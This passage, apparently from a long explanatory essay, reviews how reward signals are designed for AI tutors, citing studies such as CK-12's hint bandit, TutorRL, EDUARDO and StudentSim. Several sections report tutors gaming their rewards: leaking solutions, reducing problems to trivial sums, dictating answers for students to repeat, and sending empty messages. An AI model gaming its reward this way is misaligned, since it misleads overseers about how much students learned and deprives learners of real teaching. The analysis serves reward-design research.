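| Did they send at least four substantive messages? | 0.315 |
| Did they show understanding? | 0.150 |
| Did they show curiosity? | −0.161 |

Sending four messages therefore raised the score about twice as much as showing understanding, and asking a question that went beyond the basic requirements lowered it. A correlation in past conversations is a poor reason to train a tutor to avoid prompting such questions, even if the weights describe the 138 conversations accurately. Curious students may, for example, have asked more when the tutoring was going badly.

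The researchers then randomly assigned real students to the trained policy or to the company's existing instructions, and analysed 656 conversations with 359 students. The policy usually picked its preferred set of instructions, but 20% of the time it sampled from all 20 sets to keep exploring. Overall, the policy did not increase the reward it was trained on, averaging 0.565 against 0.569 for the existing instructions.

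Chang and colleagues also checked how often students went on to a practice exercise that day, and how well they did on it.

| | Went on to an exercise | Accuracy on exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Existing instructions | 19.6% | 71.4% |
| Policy, preferred choice | 19.1% | 75.3% |
| Policy, exploring | 28.1% | 64.3% |

Exploring produced the most practice and the lowest accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even a real drop in accuracy wouldn't necessarily mean that students learned less, because exploring might have persuaded weaker students to try an exercise, which would lower the average.

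The study reports one significant improvement. Conversations with at least five turns were about three turns shorter under the policy. Chang and colleagues call this efficiency, and they may be right, but students might also have given up sooner. Across all conversations, the difference was not significant.

The study had no pre-test, and most students never tried an exercise, so it measured what some students could do shortly after tutoring but not how much they had learned.

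### Engagement as a floor

Learners who leave or stop trying learn nothing more from the tutor. *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement* says that students must engage with a classroom task to learn from it, but that engaging doesn't guarantee they will learn.

This is a good reason to include engagement in the specification as a floor, meaning a minimum the tutor must meet. The hospital could require that at least 90% of the trainees who start the course commit to a diagnosis for every patient before seeing the answer. The tutor would earn no extra reward for exceeding that minimum or for holding trainees' attention longer.

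A floor is useful even if the test score averages over everyone who started, because that score is noisy and arrives late, while the hospital can see within days that trainees have stopped trying. The average can also stay high when a tutor loses many weak learners, if the rest make large gains.

It is better to require a minimum number of attempted diagnoses than a minimum number of minutes, because trainees can accumulate minutes by leaving a browser tab open. They can still guess, so meeting the minimum shows only that they took part. The reward can also penalize time spent while requiring a minimum number of attempts.

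Attendance could work as the floor for a voluntary course, but not for the hospital's, because trainees have to attend it anyway.

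## Choose between a quick signal and a late one

A floor on attempts keeps trainees working, but the tutor still needs a reward to maximise, and the designer has to decide how soon to measure it. The hospital could reward the tutor when a trainee who misdiagnosed a patient corrects the diagnosis after a hint. Or it could wait for the score at the end of the session, the unaided test four weeks later, or senior doctors' ratings after three months on the ward.

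The later results are closer to what the hospital wants, but there are fewer of them, and they also depend on sleep, other teachers and everything else the tutor did. A tutor trained on second tries may learn to give away answers, while one trained on ward ratings may learn nothing, because the effect of one hint is too hard to separate from everything else that affects the ratings.

### One million students and seven measures

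*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice at CK-12, an American non-profit that offers free online science courses to middle and high school students. In its practice sessions, a student who answers a question wrongly sees one piece of help and tries again. The session succeeds when the student reaches ten correct answers. Experts had written several pieces of help for most questions, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words or the first letter of the answer. Offering no help was also an option.

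For several months in 2022 and 2023, the system picked among these options at random. About one million students in six courses received help 23.8 million times, enough to evaluate 43,355 options for 10,210 questions. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute differences in later results to the help.

They then trained a multi-armed bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning with no sequence of actions to plan. For each question, the policy finds the option with the highest average reward and shows it to every student who gets that question wrong.

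CK-12's designers wanted to increase students' knowledge and engagement, and could observe neither. With their help, the researchers listed seven things the software could record:

- whether the student got the question right on the second attempt (reattempt correctness);
- an estimate of the student's ability, calculated from their first attempts at every question in the session;
- whether the session succeeded;
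- the share of later questions the student got right first time;
- whether they got the next question right;
- their average response time on later questions;
- how confident they said they were at the end, on a three-point scale.

The reward they settled on was

R = 0.4 × reattempt correctness + 0.6 × ability.

The weights are less balanced than they look. Around nine-tenths of the random variation in this reward comes from the ability term, because the ability estimate varies far more from student to student than reattempt correctness, which is either 0 or 1.

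### What second attempts miss

Among students who got the same biology question wrong, reattempt correctness correlated at 0.27 with the ability estimate but only 0.04 with getting the next question right. Success on the next question is a poor compromise between a quick measure and a late one, because it is a single answer, often about something else. Prihar and colleagues had earlier trained a policy on next-question success, and it did only slightly better than random. They had an average of 6.5 students per piece of help, so either a shortage of data or the choice of measure could explain that result.

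One question about membrane proteins shows how the quick and late measures can disagree. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Help | Students | Right on second attempt | Ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 872 | 31.3% | −0.167 ± 0.125 |
| Hint: what "mono-" means | 986 | 69.3% | 0.195 ± 0.121 |
| Hint: what "integral" means | 940 | 25.5% | −0.219 ± 0.130 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 940 | 77.4% | 0.088 ± 0.121 |
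| Definitions of "cytoplasm" and "protein" | 936 | 25.9% | −0.228 ± 0.126 |

The paragraph produced the most correct second attempts. It mentions that monotopic proteins attach to the membrane from only one side, which probably comes close to giving the answer. Students who got the hint about "mono-" had to work that out themselves, and they finished the session with the highest ability estimate, plausibly because they could reuse the prefix on other questions.

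The difference in second attempts is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The difference in ability, 0.107, is only 1.2 times its standard error, so it could be chance. If the ability difference is real, the researchers would need about 2,500 students per option to be reasonably confident of it. The second-attempt measure was also precise enough to show that two of the experts' four pieces of help did worse than no help.

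### How much more data the late measure needs

For each measure, Schmucker and colleagues report the average gap between a question's best and worst options, δ, and the average variance between students, σ², across 1,336 biology questions. With n students per option, the standard error of the difference between two options is √(2σ²/n). The gap is twice its standard error when n is 8σ²/δ².

| Measure | Gap δ | Variance σ² | σ²/δ² | Students per option |
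|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reattempt correctness | 0.230 | 0.221 | 4.2 | 33 |
| Ability estimate | 0.302 | 3.621 | 39.7 | 318 |
| Session success | 0.042 | 0.084 | 47.6 | 381 |

Comparing hints by ability therefore takes about 9.5 times as much data as comparing them by reattempt correctness. If the hospital had 60 trainees a year and its measures were equally noisy, comparing two hints would take about a year using reattempt correctness and more than ten years using ability.

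The true ratio is probably higher. Noise inflates the gap between the best and worst options. With about 420 students per option, as in the biology data, the best and worst of six equally good options would typically differ by about 0.23 in ability by chance, but by only 0.06 in reattempt correctness. A good part of the reported ability gap of 0.302 could therefore be noise. Consistent with this, options differed significantly on reattempt correctness for 83.2% of biology questions, but on ability for only 13.3%, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

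Because of this noise, choosing hints by the quick measure can improve the late measure more than choosing by the late measure itself. Suppose hint A raises ability by 0.1 more than hint B, and 400 students have seen each. With as much variation as in the biology data, the students who saw A will have the higher average ability only 77% of the time. If the hints also differ by eight percentage points on second attempts, the data will show which hint leads to more correct second attempts 99% of the time. Choosing by second attempts will then raise ability more, provided that the two measures favour the same hint on more than about 78% of questions. With 4,000 students per hint, the ability averages would also be right 99% of the time, so the quick measure would no longer have an advantage.

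Schmucker and colleagues found the same in practice. When they picked the option that led to the highest average student ability, their choices often did badly with students whose data they had set aside. On average across questions, choosing by reattempt correctness raised ability more than choosing by ability itself.

### A different target for each question

On some questions, the researchers had enough data to use the combined reward. They wrote a rule to identify these questions:

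1. Find the option with the highest combined reward and the option with the most correct second attempts.
2. Test whether the combined reward of the first option is significantly higher than that of the second, using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances.
3. If it is, use the first option. Otherwise, use the one with the most correct second attempts.

They chose how strict the test should be by trying significance levels from 0.01 to 0.1 on held-out data.

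On the membrane question, the hint about "mono-" had a combined reward of 0.394 and the paragraph had 0.363. The difference is about half its standard error, too small to pass at any of those levels, so the rule would choose the paragraph. This default is reasonable given the data, but it means the policy falls back on second attempts even on the question the researchers chose to illustrate the trade-off.

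To see how much the reward could matter, they looked at the 178 biology questions where options differed significantly in their effect on ability:

| Policy | Right on second attempt | Ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random help | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Trained on reattempt correctness | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Trained on ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| Trained on the combined reward | 63.7% | 0.332 |

On these 178 questions, the combined reward produced ability estimates as high as training on ability alone, and scored three points higher on second attempts. But the researchers picked these questions because their ability results differed, and up to 67 of them could have passed that test by chance, so the benefit of using ability is probably smaller than the table shows. On most questions, the choice of reward made almost no difference. Across all 1,336 questions, using the rule, the policies trained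 on reattempt correctness, ability and the combined reward reached ability estimates of 0.101, 0.105 and 0.104.

### The live test

The researchers then randomly assigned more than 166,000 new practice sessions to either the trained policy or random help.

| Course | Right on second attempt, random → trained | Ability estimate | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% → 68.3% | 0.866 → 1.013 | 67.6% → 71.2% |
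| Life science | 55.9% → 64.2% | 0.933 → 1.126 | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| Physical science | 55.2% → 62.6% | 0.707 → 0.759 | 50.9% → 53.5% |
| Earth science | 59.3% → 65.8% | 0.566 → 0.718 | 44.1% → 47.6% |
| Chemistry | 54.7% → 59.2% | 0.991 → 1.075 | 58.1% → 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% → 56.8% | 1.139 → 1.197 | 47.5% → 48.6% |

Every figure improved, though chance could explain the ability gains in physics and physical science and the rise in successful physics sessions. The ability gains are the most encouraging because the estimate uses only first attempts, so the tutor can't raise it just by giving away the answer to the current question. Some of the help must have carried over to other questions.

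Random help is easy to beat because some of the options are worse than no help. On past biology data, always showing the paragraph gave 61.5% correct second attempts and an ability estimate of 0.089, while the trained policy reached 67.3% and 0.112 on the same questions. Most of the questions tested recall. The researchers also trained only on sessions with at least five questions, so training did not penalize the policy for help that made students leave after the third.

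The late measure in this study came only at the end of the same session, usually on the same topic, so the study doesn't establish that students remembered more a month later. A delayed test would presumably be noisier still, and a million students were barely enough for the end-of-session measure.

Personalising the help would divide the data further. The researchers tested about 7,500 options to see whether giving each one only to certain students would beat giving everyone the option that was best on average. They found a significant benefit for three options when the outcome was reattempt correctness, and for one when it was ability.

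### Which decision deserves the credit?

CK-12 could evaluate each piece of help separately because it chose the help at random and had hundreds of students for each option, so the effects of everything else in the session averaged out. This is harder when a tutor makes a series of decisions that depend on each other and only the final result counts. The tutor then has to work out which decisions caused the result. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a thesis on tutoring systems, calls this the classical credit-assignment problem.

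Deep Thought, a tutor for logic proofs at North Carolina State University, has this problem. Before most problems, it decides whether to show the student a worked example or have them solve the problem. It makes about 19 such decisions per student, which allows more than 500,000 sequences, but its developers had records from only 786 students. If a student does well at the end, the developers can't tell from the final score whether the fourth worked example helped.

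Giving the reward in smaller pieces can change what the tutor learns, even if the pieces add up to the same total. *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework* (Shen, 2018) trained two policies on the same records from the Deep Thought tutor. Students solve the last problem of each of the tutor's six levels without help, and both rewards were based on their scores on these problems. One policy got an immediate reward, the change in score from one level to the next. The other got a delayed reward, the whole change from level 1 to level 6, at the end. For a student who scores 40, 55, 50, 60, 70 and 75, the immediate rewards are 15, −5, 10, 10 and 5, which add up to the delayed reward of 35.

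The policies nevertheless favored opposite activities. With immediate rewards, 65 of the policy's rules called for a worked example and 21 for solving a problem. With the delayed reward, 18 called for a worked example and 48 for solving a problem. Some of this difference may be because training discounts later rewards and because the two policies used different information about the student.

Among the 94 students who finished the experiment, exam scores did not differ significantly between the two policies and random choice. Shen reports an advantage for immediate rewards among "responsive" students, but this is weak evidence because the responsive students were those who had worked more slowly at the start in this experiment and faster in the previous one.

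### Working out the missing rewards

Deep Thought has a score at every level, but many tutors have only a final test. Azizsoltani, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent*, proposed estimating the missing immediate rewards from final results. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of students' situations, the tutor's decisions and each student's final result.
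2. Assume that every decision had its own reward, which nobody observed, and that similar decisions in similar situations had similar rewards.
3. Find the most probable rewards, given that each student's rewards should add up to roughly their final result.
4. Train the policy on these inferred rewards as if someone had observed them.

Suppose one student sees a worked example, solves a problem and gains 8 points, while another sees two worked examples and gains 4. If every worked example is worth the same, each is worth 2 points and the solved problem is worth 6. This calculation needs both students' results because they had different lessons, and the first result alone doesn't show how to divide the 8 points between the example and the problem.

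Real results are noisy and situations vary, so the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Write R for the list of final results and r for the unknown rewards. The matrix D adds up each student's rewards, with any discount for delay, so that R = Dr + noise. If μ is the reward expected before seeing any results, C describes how similar the decisions are, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix, the best estimate of r is

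μ + CDᵀ(DCDᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹(R − Dμ).

The last bracket is how much better or worse each student did than expected. The rest of the formula divides that difference among the decisions, giving similar decisions similar shares.

The method works well where researchers can check it against real rewards. They hid the immediate rewards in nine simple computer games and used the method to infer them. In seven of the games, policies trained on the inferred rewards did at least as well as policies trained on the real ones. The evidence from students is weaker. *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction* (Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues, 2019) describes two classroom experiments with Deep Thought. In spring 2018, 33 students completed the experiment with a policy trained on delayed rewards and 41 with random choices. In autumn, 41 completed it with a policy trained on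 inferred rewards and 43 with random choices. Neither policy was significantly better than random overall, although both had looked good in estimates from past data.

The inferred-reward policy did help students who started out strong (p = 0.024), but there were only 42 of them. No experiment compared the two trained policies directly. Random choice is also a strong baseline, because it tends to mix worked examples with problem solving, a mix recommended in other research.

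The final reward for these policies was the improvement in "learning efficiency", a level's score divided by the minutes spent on it. Scores could be as low as −100, so the tutor could raise its reward by making a student with a negative score take longer. A score of −50 gives an efficiency of −5 after 10 minutes and −2.5 after 20. Inferring immediate rewards can't correct this, because they have to add up to the same final reward.

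The calculation also gets slow, since its running time grows with the cube of the amount of data. *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks* (2021), from the same group, replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network. The network estimates a reward for each decision, and training reduces the squared difference between the sum of those estimates and the final result. The network can keep updating as new students arrive. On 32 of 40 Atari games, policies trained on its estimates did better than policies trained on only the delayed reward.

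### Predicting the late result

Inferring rewards still requires waiting for every student's final result. The surrogate index, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed, predicts that result from several quick measures. The hospital could build one as follows:

1. Take an earlier group of trainees with both quick measures, such as unaided accuracy and the tests they ordered, and scores six months later.
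2. Fit a model that predicts the six-month score from the quick measures and what each trainee knew at the start.
3. Apply the model to new trainees as soon as their quick measures are available.
4. Compare ways of teaching by the average prediction, or use each trainee's prediction as the tutor's reward.

The index is the expected value of the late result, given the quick measures and the trainee's starting characteristics. The simplest version, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate", multiplies the effect on one quick measure by a conversion factor.

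An index can be less noisy than the result it predicts, because it isn't affected by what happens to trainees after it is measured. If the index explains a quarter of the variation in six-month scores and its assumptions hold, comparing two ways of teaching with it takes about a quarter as many trainees as comparing them with the scores.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions. The first is that nothing hidden influences both which teaching a trainee gets and how well they do. Random assignment ensures this. The second, surrogacy, is the hardest to meet. It requires that knowing how a trainee was taught would not improve the prediction of the late result once the designer knows the trainee's quick measures and starting characteristics. The third, comparability, requires that the same quick measures predict the same late result in the old group and the new one.

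Surrogacy can fail because teaching affects the late result in a way the quick measures don't capture. More measures help with that. It can also fail because of something unmeasured, such as motivation. Motivated trainees may do well on second attempts and also study at home, so the index would count the effect of studying as an effect of the second attempts. In the worst case, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), a change improves the short-term measure but worsens the long-term result, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

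An index that was accurate under an old policy can become inaccurate under a newly trained one. Suppose that under the old tutor, trainees who got 50% of second attempts right scored 55 six months later, and those who got 80% right scored 70. The designer rewards the new tutor with an index that adds five points for every ten-percentage-point rise in correct second attempts. The tutor learns to give away more of the diagnosis in its hints, and the share of correct second attempts rises from 50% to 80%. The index predicts a 15-point improvement, but the trainees have learned nothing extra and still score 55, because a correct second attempt now mostly reflects the hint instead of their understanding.

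Businesses have had some success with the method. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) checked it against past experiments at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of running more and faster tests probably outweighs the loss of reliability. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to predict a company's revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy trained directly on the first one to six months' revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

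These results are a reason to try an index in teaching, but a tutor that can write any hint has many more ways to raise its index than a company choosing among a few offers. Designers can make the index harder to inflate by building it from unaided answers to new questions, which a generous hint can't directly improve. They also need to keep collecting late results. The hospital could give the six-month test to a random sample of trainees taught by each new version of the tutor, and stop training on the index if their scores fall well below what it predicted.

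## Reward what the student can do without the tutor

Unaided answers to new questions are also a natural reward for a language model that tutors in conversation, but it is difficult to get enough of them. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes a typical training run as 100 steps of 256 tutoring dialogues, with 16 test attempts after each dialogue. That makes 25,600 dialogues and about 410,000 test attempts within 10 to 12 hours. No school or hospital could supply that many students, so developers use a simulated student, usually a second language model. What the tutor learns then depends on how developers test this student and how closely it resembles a person.

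### Retesting the tutored problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor now called TutorRL in this way. The tutor started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small language models. Training changed only the tutor. The two discussed a mathematics problem for up to 16 turns. The student then tried the problem several times with the whole conversation in view, and the share of correct answers was the first part of the tutor's reward.

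The cheapest way to raise that share is to state the answer in the conversation, where the student can copy it. So the researchers had another language model check each conversation for leaked answers and for helpfulness, and subtracted a penalty if it failed any check. The reward is

r = s − λ(1 − p).

Here, s is the share of correct answers after the conversation, p is 1 if the conversation passes every check and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

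The penalty needed to make guidance the better choice depends on the problem. Suppose telling the student the answer leads to 90% correct attempts on every problem. If good guidance leads to 70%, any penalty above 0.2 is enough. On a harder problem where guidance leads to only 20%, the penalty has to exceed 0.7.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a separate tutor at each of several penalties and tested it on 500 new problems:

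| Penalty λ | Rise in problems solved (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations and had the highest score for problems solved. Larger penalties generally reduced both figures, but not smoothly.

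The leaks at penalties of 1 and above are odd, because the tutor had nothing to gain from them. Since s is at most 1, a conversation that fails a check at those penalties gets a reward of zero or less, and one that passes gets zero or more. Training may have stopped too early, or the tutor may have leaked in ways that the training judge missed but the different model used in the final test caught. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did find that tutors with low penalties took shortcuts such as asking the student for "2+3=?", which leaves the student only the last sum to do.

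### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues changed the test itself. Their system, EDUARDO, scores a dialogue in six steps:

1. **Write a variant.** Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites the tutored problem with new numbers or a new story, keeping the method of solution. It then solves the variant afresh, and the researchers keep the variant only if the two answers agree.
2. **Test the student first.** The student, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts the variant 16 times before any tutoring.
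3. **Hold the dialogue.** The tutor sends up to 11 messages about the original problem. It sees neither the variant nor the answer to the original.
4. **Hide the tutor's words.** The program replaces every tutor message in the transcript with "(hidden)" and keeps the student's own messages.
5. **Test the student again.** The student attempts the variant 16 more times with this masked transcript in view.
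6. **Apply two gates.** A language model judges whether everything the tutor said was correct and whether it handed over the solution. If the dialogue fails either gate, a fixed penalty replaces the reward.

One original problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant asks for the same sum for 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so copying the first answer earns nothing. But the numbers are 5 × 17,017 and 2 × 17,017, so they share four of their five prime factors. A student that wrote down 7, 11, 13 and 17 during the dialogue already has most of the second answer. Other pairs share only the method, but an "unseen" problem can be very similar to the original.

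The mask is necessary because the simulated student has no memory apart from the text in front of it. If the tutor's worked solution stays in that text, the student can copy from it during the test. Once the tutor's words are hidden, the tutor can raise the score only by getting the student to write something useful.

This suits a language model better than a person. People remember some of what a good teacher tells them, and a worked example is sometimes the best way to teach. Under the mask, the tutor gets no reward for an explanation unless the student puts part of it into its own messages. The hospital wouldn't need a mask for its trainees, because it could test them without the tutor four weeks later and count whatever they remembered, whether they or the tutor said it first.

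A dialogue fails the handover gate if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic to do. Phrasing the hint as a question doesn't help. "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling because it contains the key step.

The correctness gate fails a tutor that makes a false statement, confirms a wrong step, never flags a student's error, or dictates words for the student to repeat. Macina and colleagues saw dictation during development, when tutors stated the answer and asked the student to say it back. This put the answer in the student's own messages, which the mask leaves visible. Other tutors sent messages with no content and were rewarded for whatever the student worked out alone.

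### One dialogue, scored

Write "pre" and "post" for the share of the 16 attempts that the student gets right before and after the dialogue. The gain g is

- (post − pre) / (1 − pre) if the student improved;
- post − pre if it did not.

The first line is the normalised gain. Using the plain difference for losses avoids the huge negative scores that normalised gain can give strong starters. The reward is then

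- g × L if the dialogue passes both gates and g is positive;
- g if it passes both gates and g is zero or negative;
- −0.2 if it fails either gate.

L is a discount for length. It equals 1 if each tutor message is at most 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the private reasoning behind it is at most 512.

Suppose the student solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and 8 of 16 after it. The shares are 0.25 and 0.50, so g is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33.

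| What happened in the dialogue | Student's result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both gates, short messages | 4 → 8 | +0.33 |
| Passed both gates, every message 300 tokens long | 4 → 8 | +0.17 |
| Tutor handed over the solution | 4 → 8 | −0.20 |
| Tutor said something false | 4 → 8 | −0.20 |
| Passed both gates, but the student did slightly worse | 4 → 3 | −0.06 |

For this student, failing a gate lowers the reward by 0.53 compared with the first row, while one more correct attempt adds only 0.08. So a tutor can't make up for handing over the answer by getting a better test result, which it could do in TutorRL when the penalty was small. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a version in which a failed check replaced the reward. That tutor leaked the solution in 5.3% of conversations, but it raised the share of problems solved by only 12.6 points.

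With only 16 attempts in the second test, the reward in the first row could easily fall anywhere from 0.17 to 0.50 by chance, so small differences in teaching are hard to detect.

### The same gain, with or without the answer

Macina and colleagues trained a small tutor (4 billion parameters) four times, once with the full method and three times with one part missing, to find out which parts mattered. They tested each version on 494 new problems. The last column gives results from a separate scoring model, which compared the tutor's next message with what a human teacher had written at the same point in a dialogue.

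| Training recipe | Gain on the variant (95% interval) | Dialogues with handover | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | +0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 (0.20 to 0.27) | 61% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | +0.23 (0.19 to 0.27) | 47% | 56% |
| Without the mask | +0.24 (0.20 to 0.27) | 13% | 65% |

The 13% in the last row is unreliable because 27% of that tutor's messages were empty, and an empty message can't give the student anything. They were empty because the tutor's private reasoning often used up its whole allowance.

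The gain on the variant is almost the same in every row, although the tutor without gates gave students the solution about twice as often as the full version did. Someone who looked only at the gain would have had no reason to prefer one tutor to another.

Macina and colleagues attribute this to the student's gain levelling off at about 0.24, whether it constructs the answer or copies it. That makes sense because training never changes the student model, so the same steps in its messages help it equally on the next problem, whoever thought of them. A person tends to remember a method better after working it out than after copying it, but this student has no memory that the extra effort could strengthen.

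Much of the gain doesn't require good teaching either. In this test, TutorRL gave away solutions in 83% of dialogues and the untrained model it started from did so in 93%, yet their gains were still +0.13 and +0.14, respectively. The student's own attempts stay in the transcript and serve as notes.

So the new test removed the advantage of telling students the answer but added no penalty for it. Language models start with a strong tendency to answer questions, and the reward did not discourage this until the researchers added the gates.

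The gates didn't completely solve the problem, since the small tutor still gave away the solution in 31% of dialogues. The largest EDUARDO tutor, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 9%, the same rate as before training. Training did raise its gain from +0.22 to +0.29.

These percentages also depend heavily on the judge model. For the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported leaks in 29% of conversations, and Macina and colleagues reported 93%. The two studies used different judges and somewhat different set-ups, so it is safer to compare tutors within one study than across the two.

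The comparison of recipes has other weaknesses. It involved no human learners, and the researchers trained each version only once, at one model size. The intervals in the table account for the choice of test problems but not for randomness in training, so another run might give different handover rates. The preference scores are also less clear-cut on a second set of dialogues, where the tutor without gates did slightly better than the full version (74% against 72%).

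### What a single problem can't reward

Macina and colleagues also looked at how training changed the largest tutor's teaching. They had a language model sort its messages into 13 kinds:

| Kind of message | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Request to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
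| Encouragement | 1.7% | 2.0% |

EDUARDO rewarded the tutor for what the student could do without it, but the tutor's requests for the student to work independently fell to 0%. Teachers set independent work so that students gradually need less help, a benefit that appears over several problems. In EDUARDO, the dialogue covers one problem and the test comes straight afterwards, so the benefit has no time to appear. Similarly, Hallmark's policy cut reviews because its simulated student never forgot anything.

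Encouragement stayed rare, presumably because it earns nothing from a student that can't lose heart.

The researchers see the rise in requests for justification as the tutor's own discovery, since the reward doesn't specify any teaching techniques. But during training the tutor was instructed to let students choose the method and put ideas into their own words, so some of the rise may come from the tutor getting better at following those instructions.

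A designer could reward independent work by making each dialogue cover five problems and testing the student after the last. That would make it harder to tell which message helped, and the simulated student would have to stay in character for much longer. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second difficulty in a physics game and a pharmacy simulation, where a session can run to 185 actions. A language model that chooses one action at a time tends to drift away from the kind of student it is meant to imitate. Planning a stretch of the session first made the model behave more consistently.

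But when Radmehr and colleagues had only three real examples of each kind of student, the simulated students covered less of the range of real behaviour. They note that rare behaviour often comes from the students a designer most wants to help.

### A student that is too ready to take hints

A simulated student can be accurate in one respect and not in another. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things to check: whether the simulated student behaves like a real one, for example in its errors and requests for help; whether its ability matches that of the student it represents; and whether it changes as a real student would when the tutor does something different. A reward depends most on the third, because training compares what happens after different tutor messages.

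In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build better simulated students from records of real people learning chess, English writing and mathematics. They trained one model on many learners' records, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals. They scored the copies on fidelity (matching what the learner did) and responsiveness (reaching the right answer after a tutor's hint). For chess, they compared the copies with GPT-5.4, prompted to play as each player, and with Maia2, a program that predicts human moves but can't read hints.

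| Simulated chess player | Predicts the player's actual move | Finds the best move after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 52% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 72% |
| Maia2 | 45% | 27% |

StudentSim also did best in the other two subjects, though in mathematics its lead over GPT-5.4 on fidelity was small (64% against 61%).

The fidelity score is a fair test because it uses what real players did. The responsiveness score compares the simulated student with the correct answer, not with what the real student did after a hint. For chess and mathematics, language models wrote the hints long after the players and students had made their mistakes, so nobody knows how those people would have reacted. A simulated student that accepted every hint would score 100%, though real students often misunderstand or ignore hints.

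The simulated chess players also learned the same readiness from their training examples, because every example with a hint ended in the correct answer. They found the best move 17% of the time when no training examples included hints, and 83% of the time when just 2.5% did.

Yang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training a tutor requires finding out whether its guidance leads where it should, and that collecting real reactions to every hint would be too expensive. But a student that takes nearly all hints will make mediocre ones look effective, even though one that ignored them all would be useless for training.

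### A chess tutor and its rivals

Yang and colleagues then used their simulated student to train a chess tutor. The tutor sees a position and a player's recorded mistake, and writes some guidance. The simulated student reads it and chooses a new move. If the new move is better than the old one by d centipawns (hundredths of a pawn, as a chess engine values the positions), the basic reward is

tanh(d / 500),

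with d capped at 1,500 in either direction. An improvement of 500 centipawns earns 0.76.

This is the same kind of test as TutorRL's, because the student retries the same position with the tutor's words in view. Naming the best move should therefore be the easiest way to earn the reward. StudentSim's players found the best move after 99.6% of hints that directly explained the correction, but after only 76% of Socratic hints, which use questions to lead the player towards it.

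A style factor works against this by multiplying the basic reward by exp(−2(1 − q)), where q is the estimated probability that the guidance is Socratic. The improvement above earns 0.62 when q is 0.9 and 0.13 when q is 0.1. A second factor shrinks the reward if the guidance misdescribes the board, for example by mentioning a piece that isn't there.

Because the factors multiply the basic reward, they also shrink it when it is negative. A tutor whose guidance leads to a worse move is therefore penalized less if that guidance also misdescribes the board. EDUARDO avoids this problem by applying its length discount only to gains.

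Eight competitive chess players compared this tutor with two others. One had the same starting point but no reinforcement learning. The other was trained on the basic reward alone, with GPT-5.4 playing the student. The players didn't know which tutor had written what, and produced 74 sets of ratings on 30 positions.

| Tutor | No seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers Socratic teaching (1–5) |
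|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student, plus both factors | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor ranked first on every measure, including among the three strongest players. But its reward differed from the GPT-5.4 reward in both the simulated student and the two factors. The tutor improved most in accuracy and Socratic style, which the factors reward directly, and much less in the general quality of its guidance, which they target less directly.

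Yang and colleagues credit their simulator with all of this, because both factors rely on its internal workings and GPT-5.4 doesn't give outsiders access to its own. But the factors score only the tutor's explanation, so the researchers could have added them to the GPT-5.4 reward too. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much the more realistic student contributed.

The tutor also trained with the model of all players together, so its training didn't use the individual copies. The raters judged explanations, and the study didn't measure whether anyone got better at chess.

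### How simulated students differ from real ones

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones, using online chats in which human tutors helped middle school students with mathematics. At each turn, a language model predicted the student's next message, and the researchers compared the prediction with the real message.

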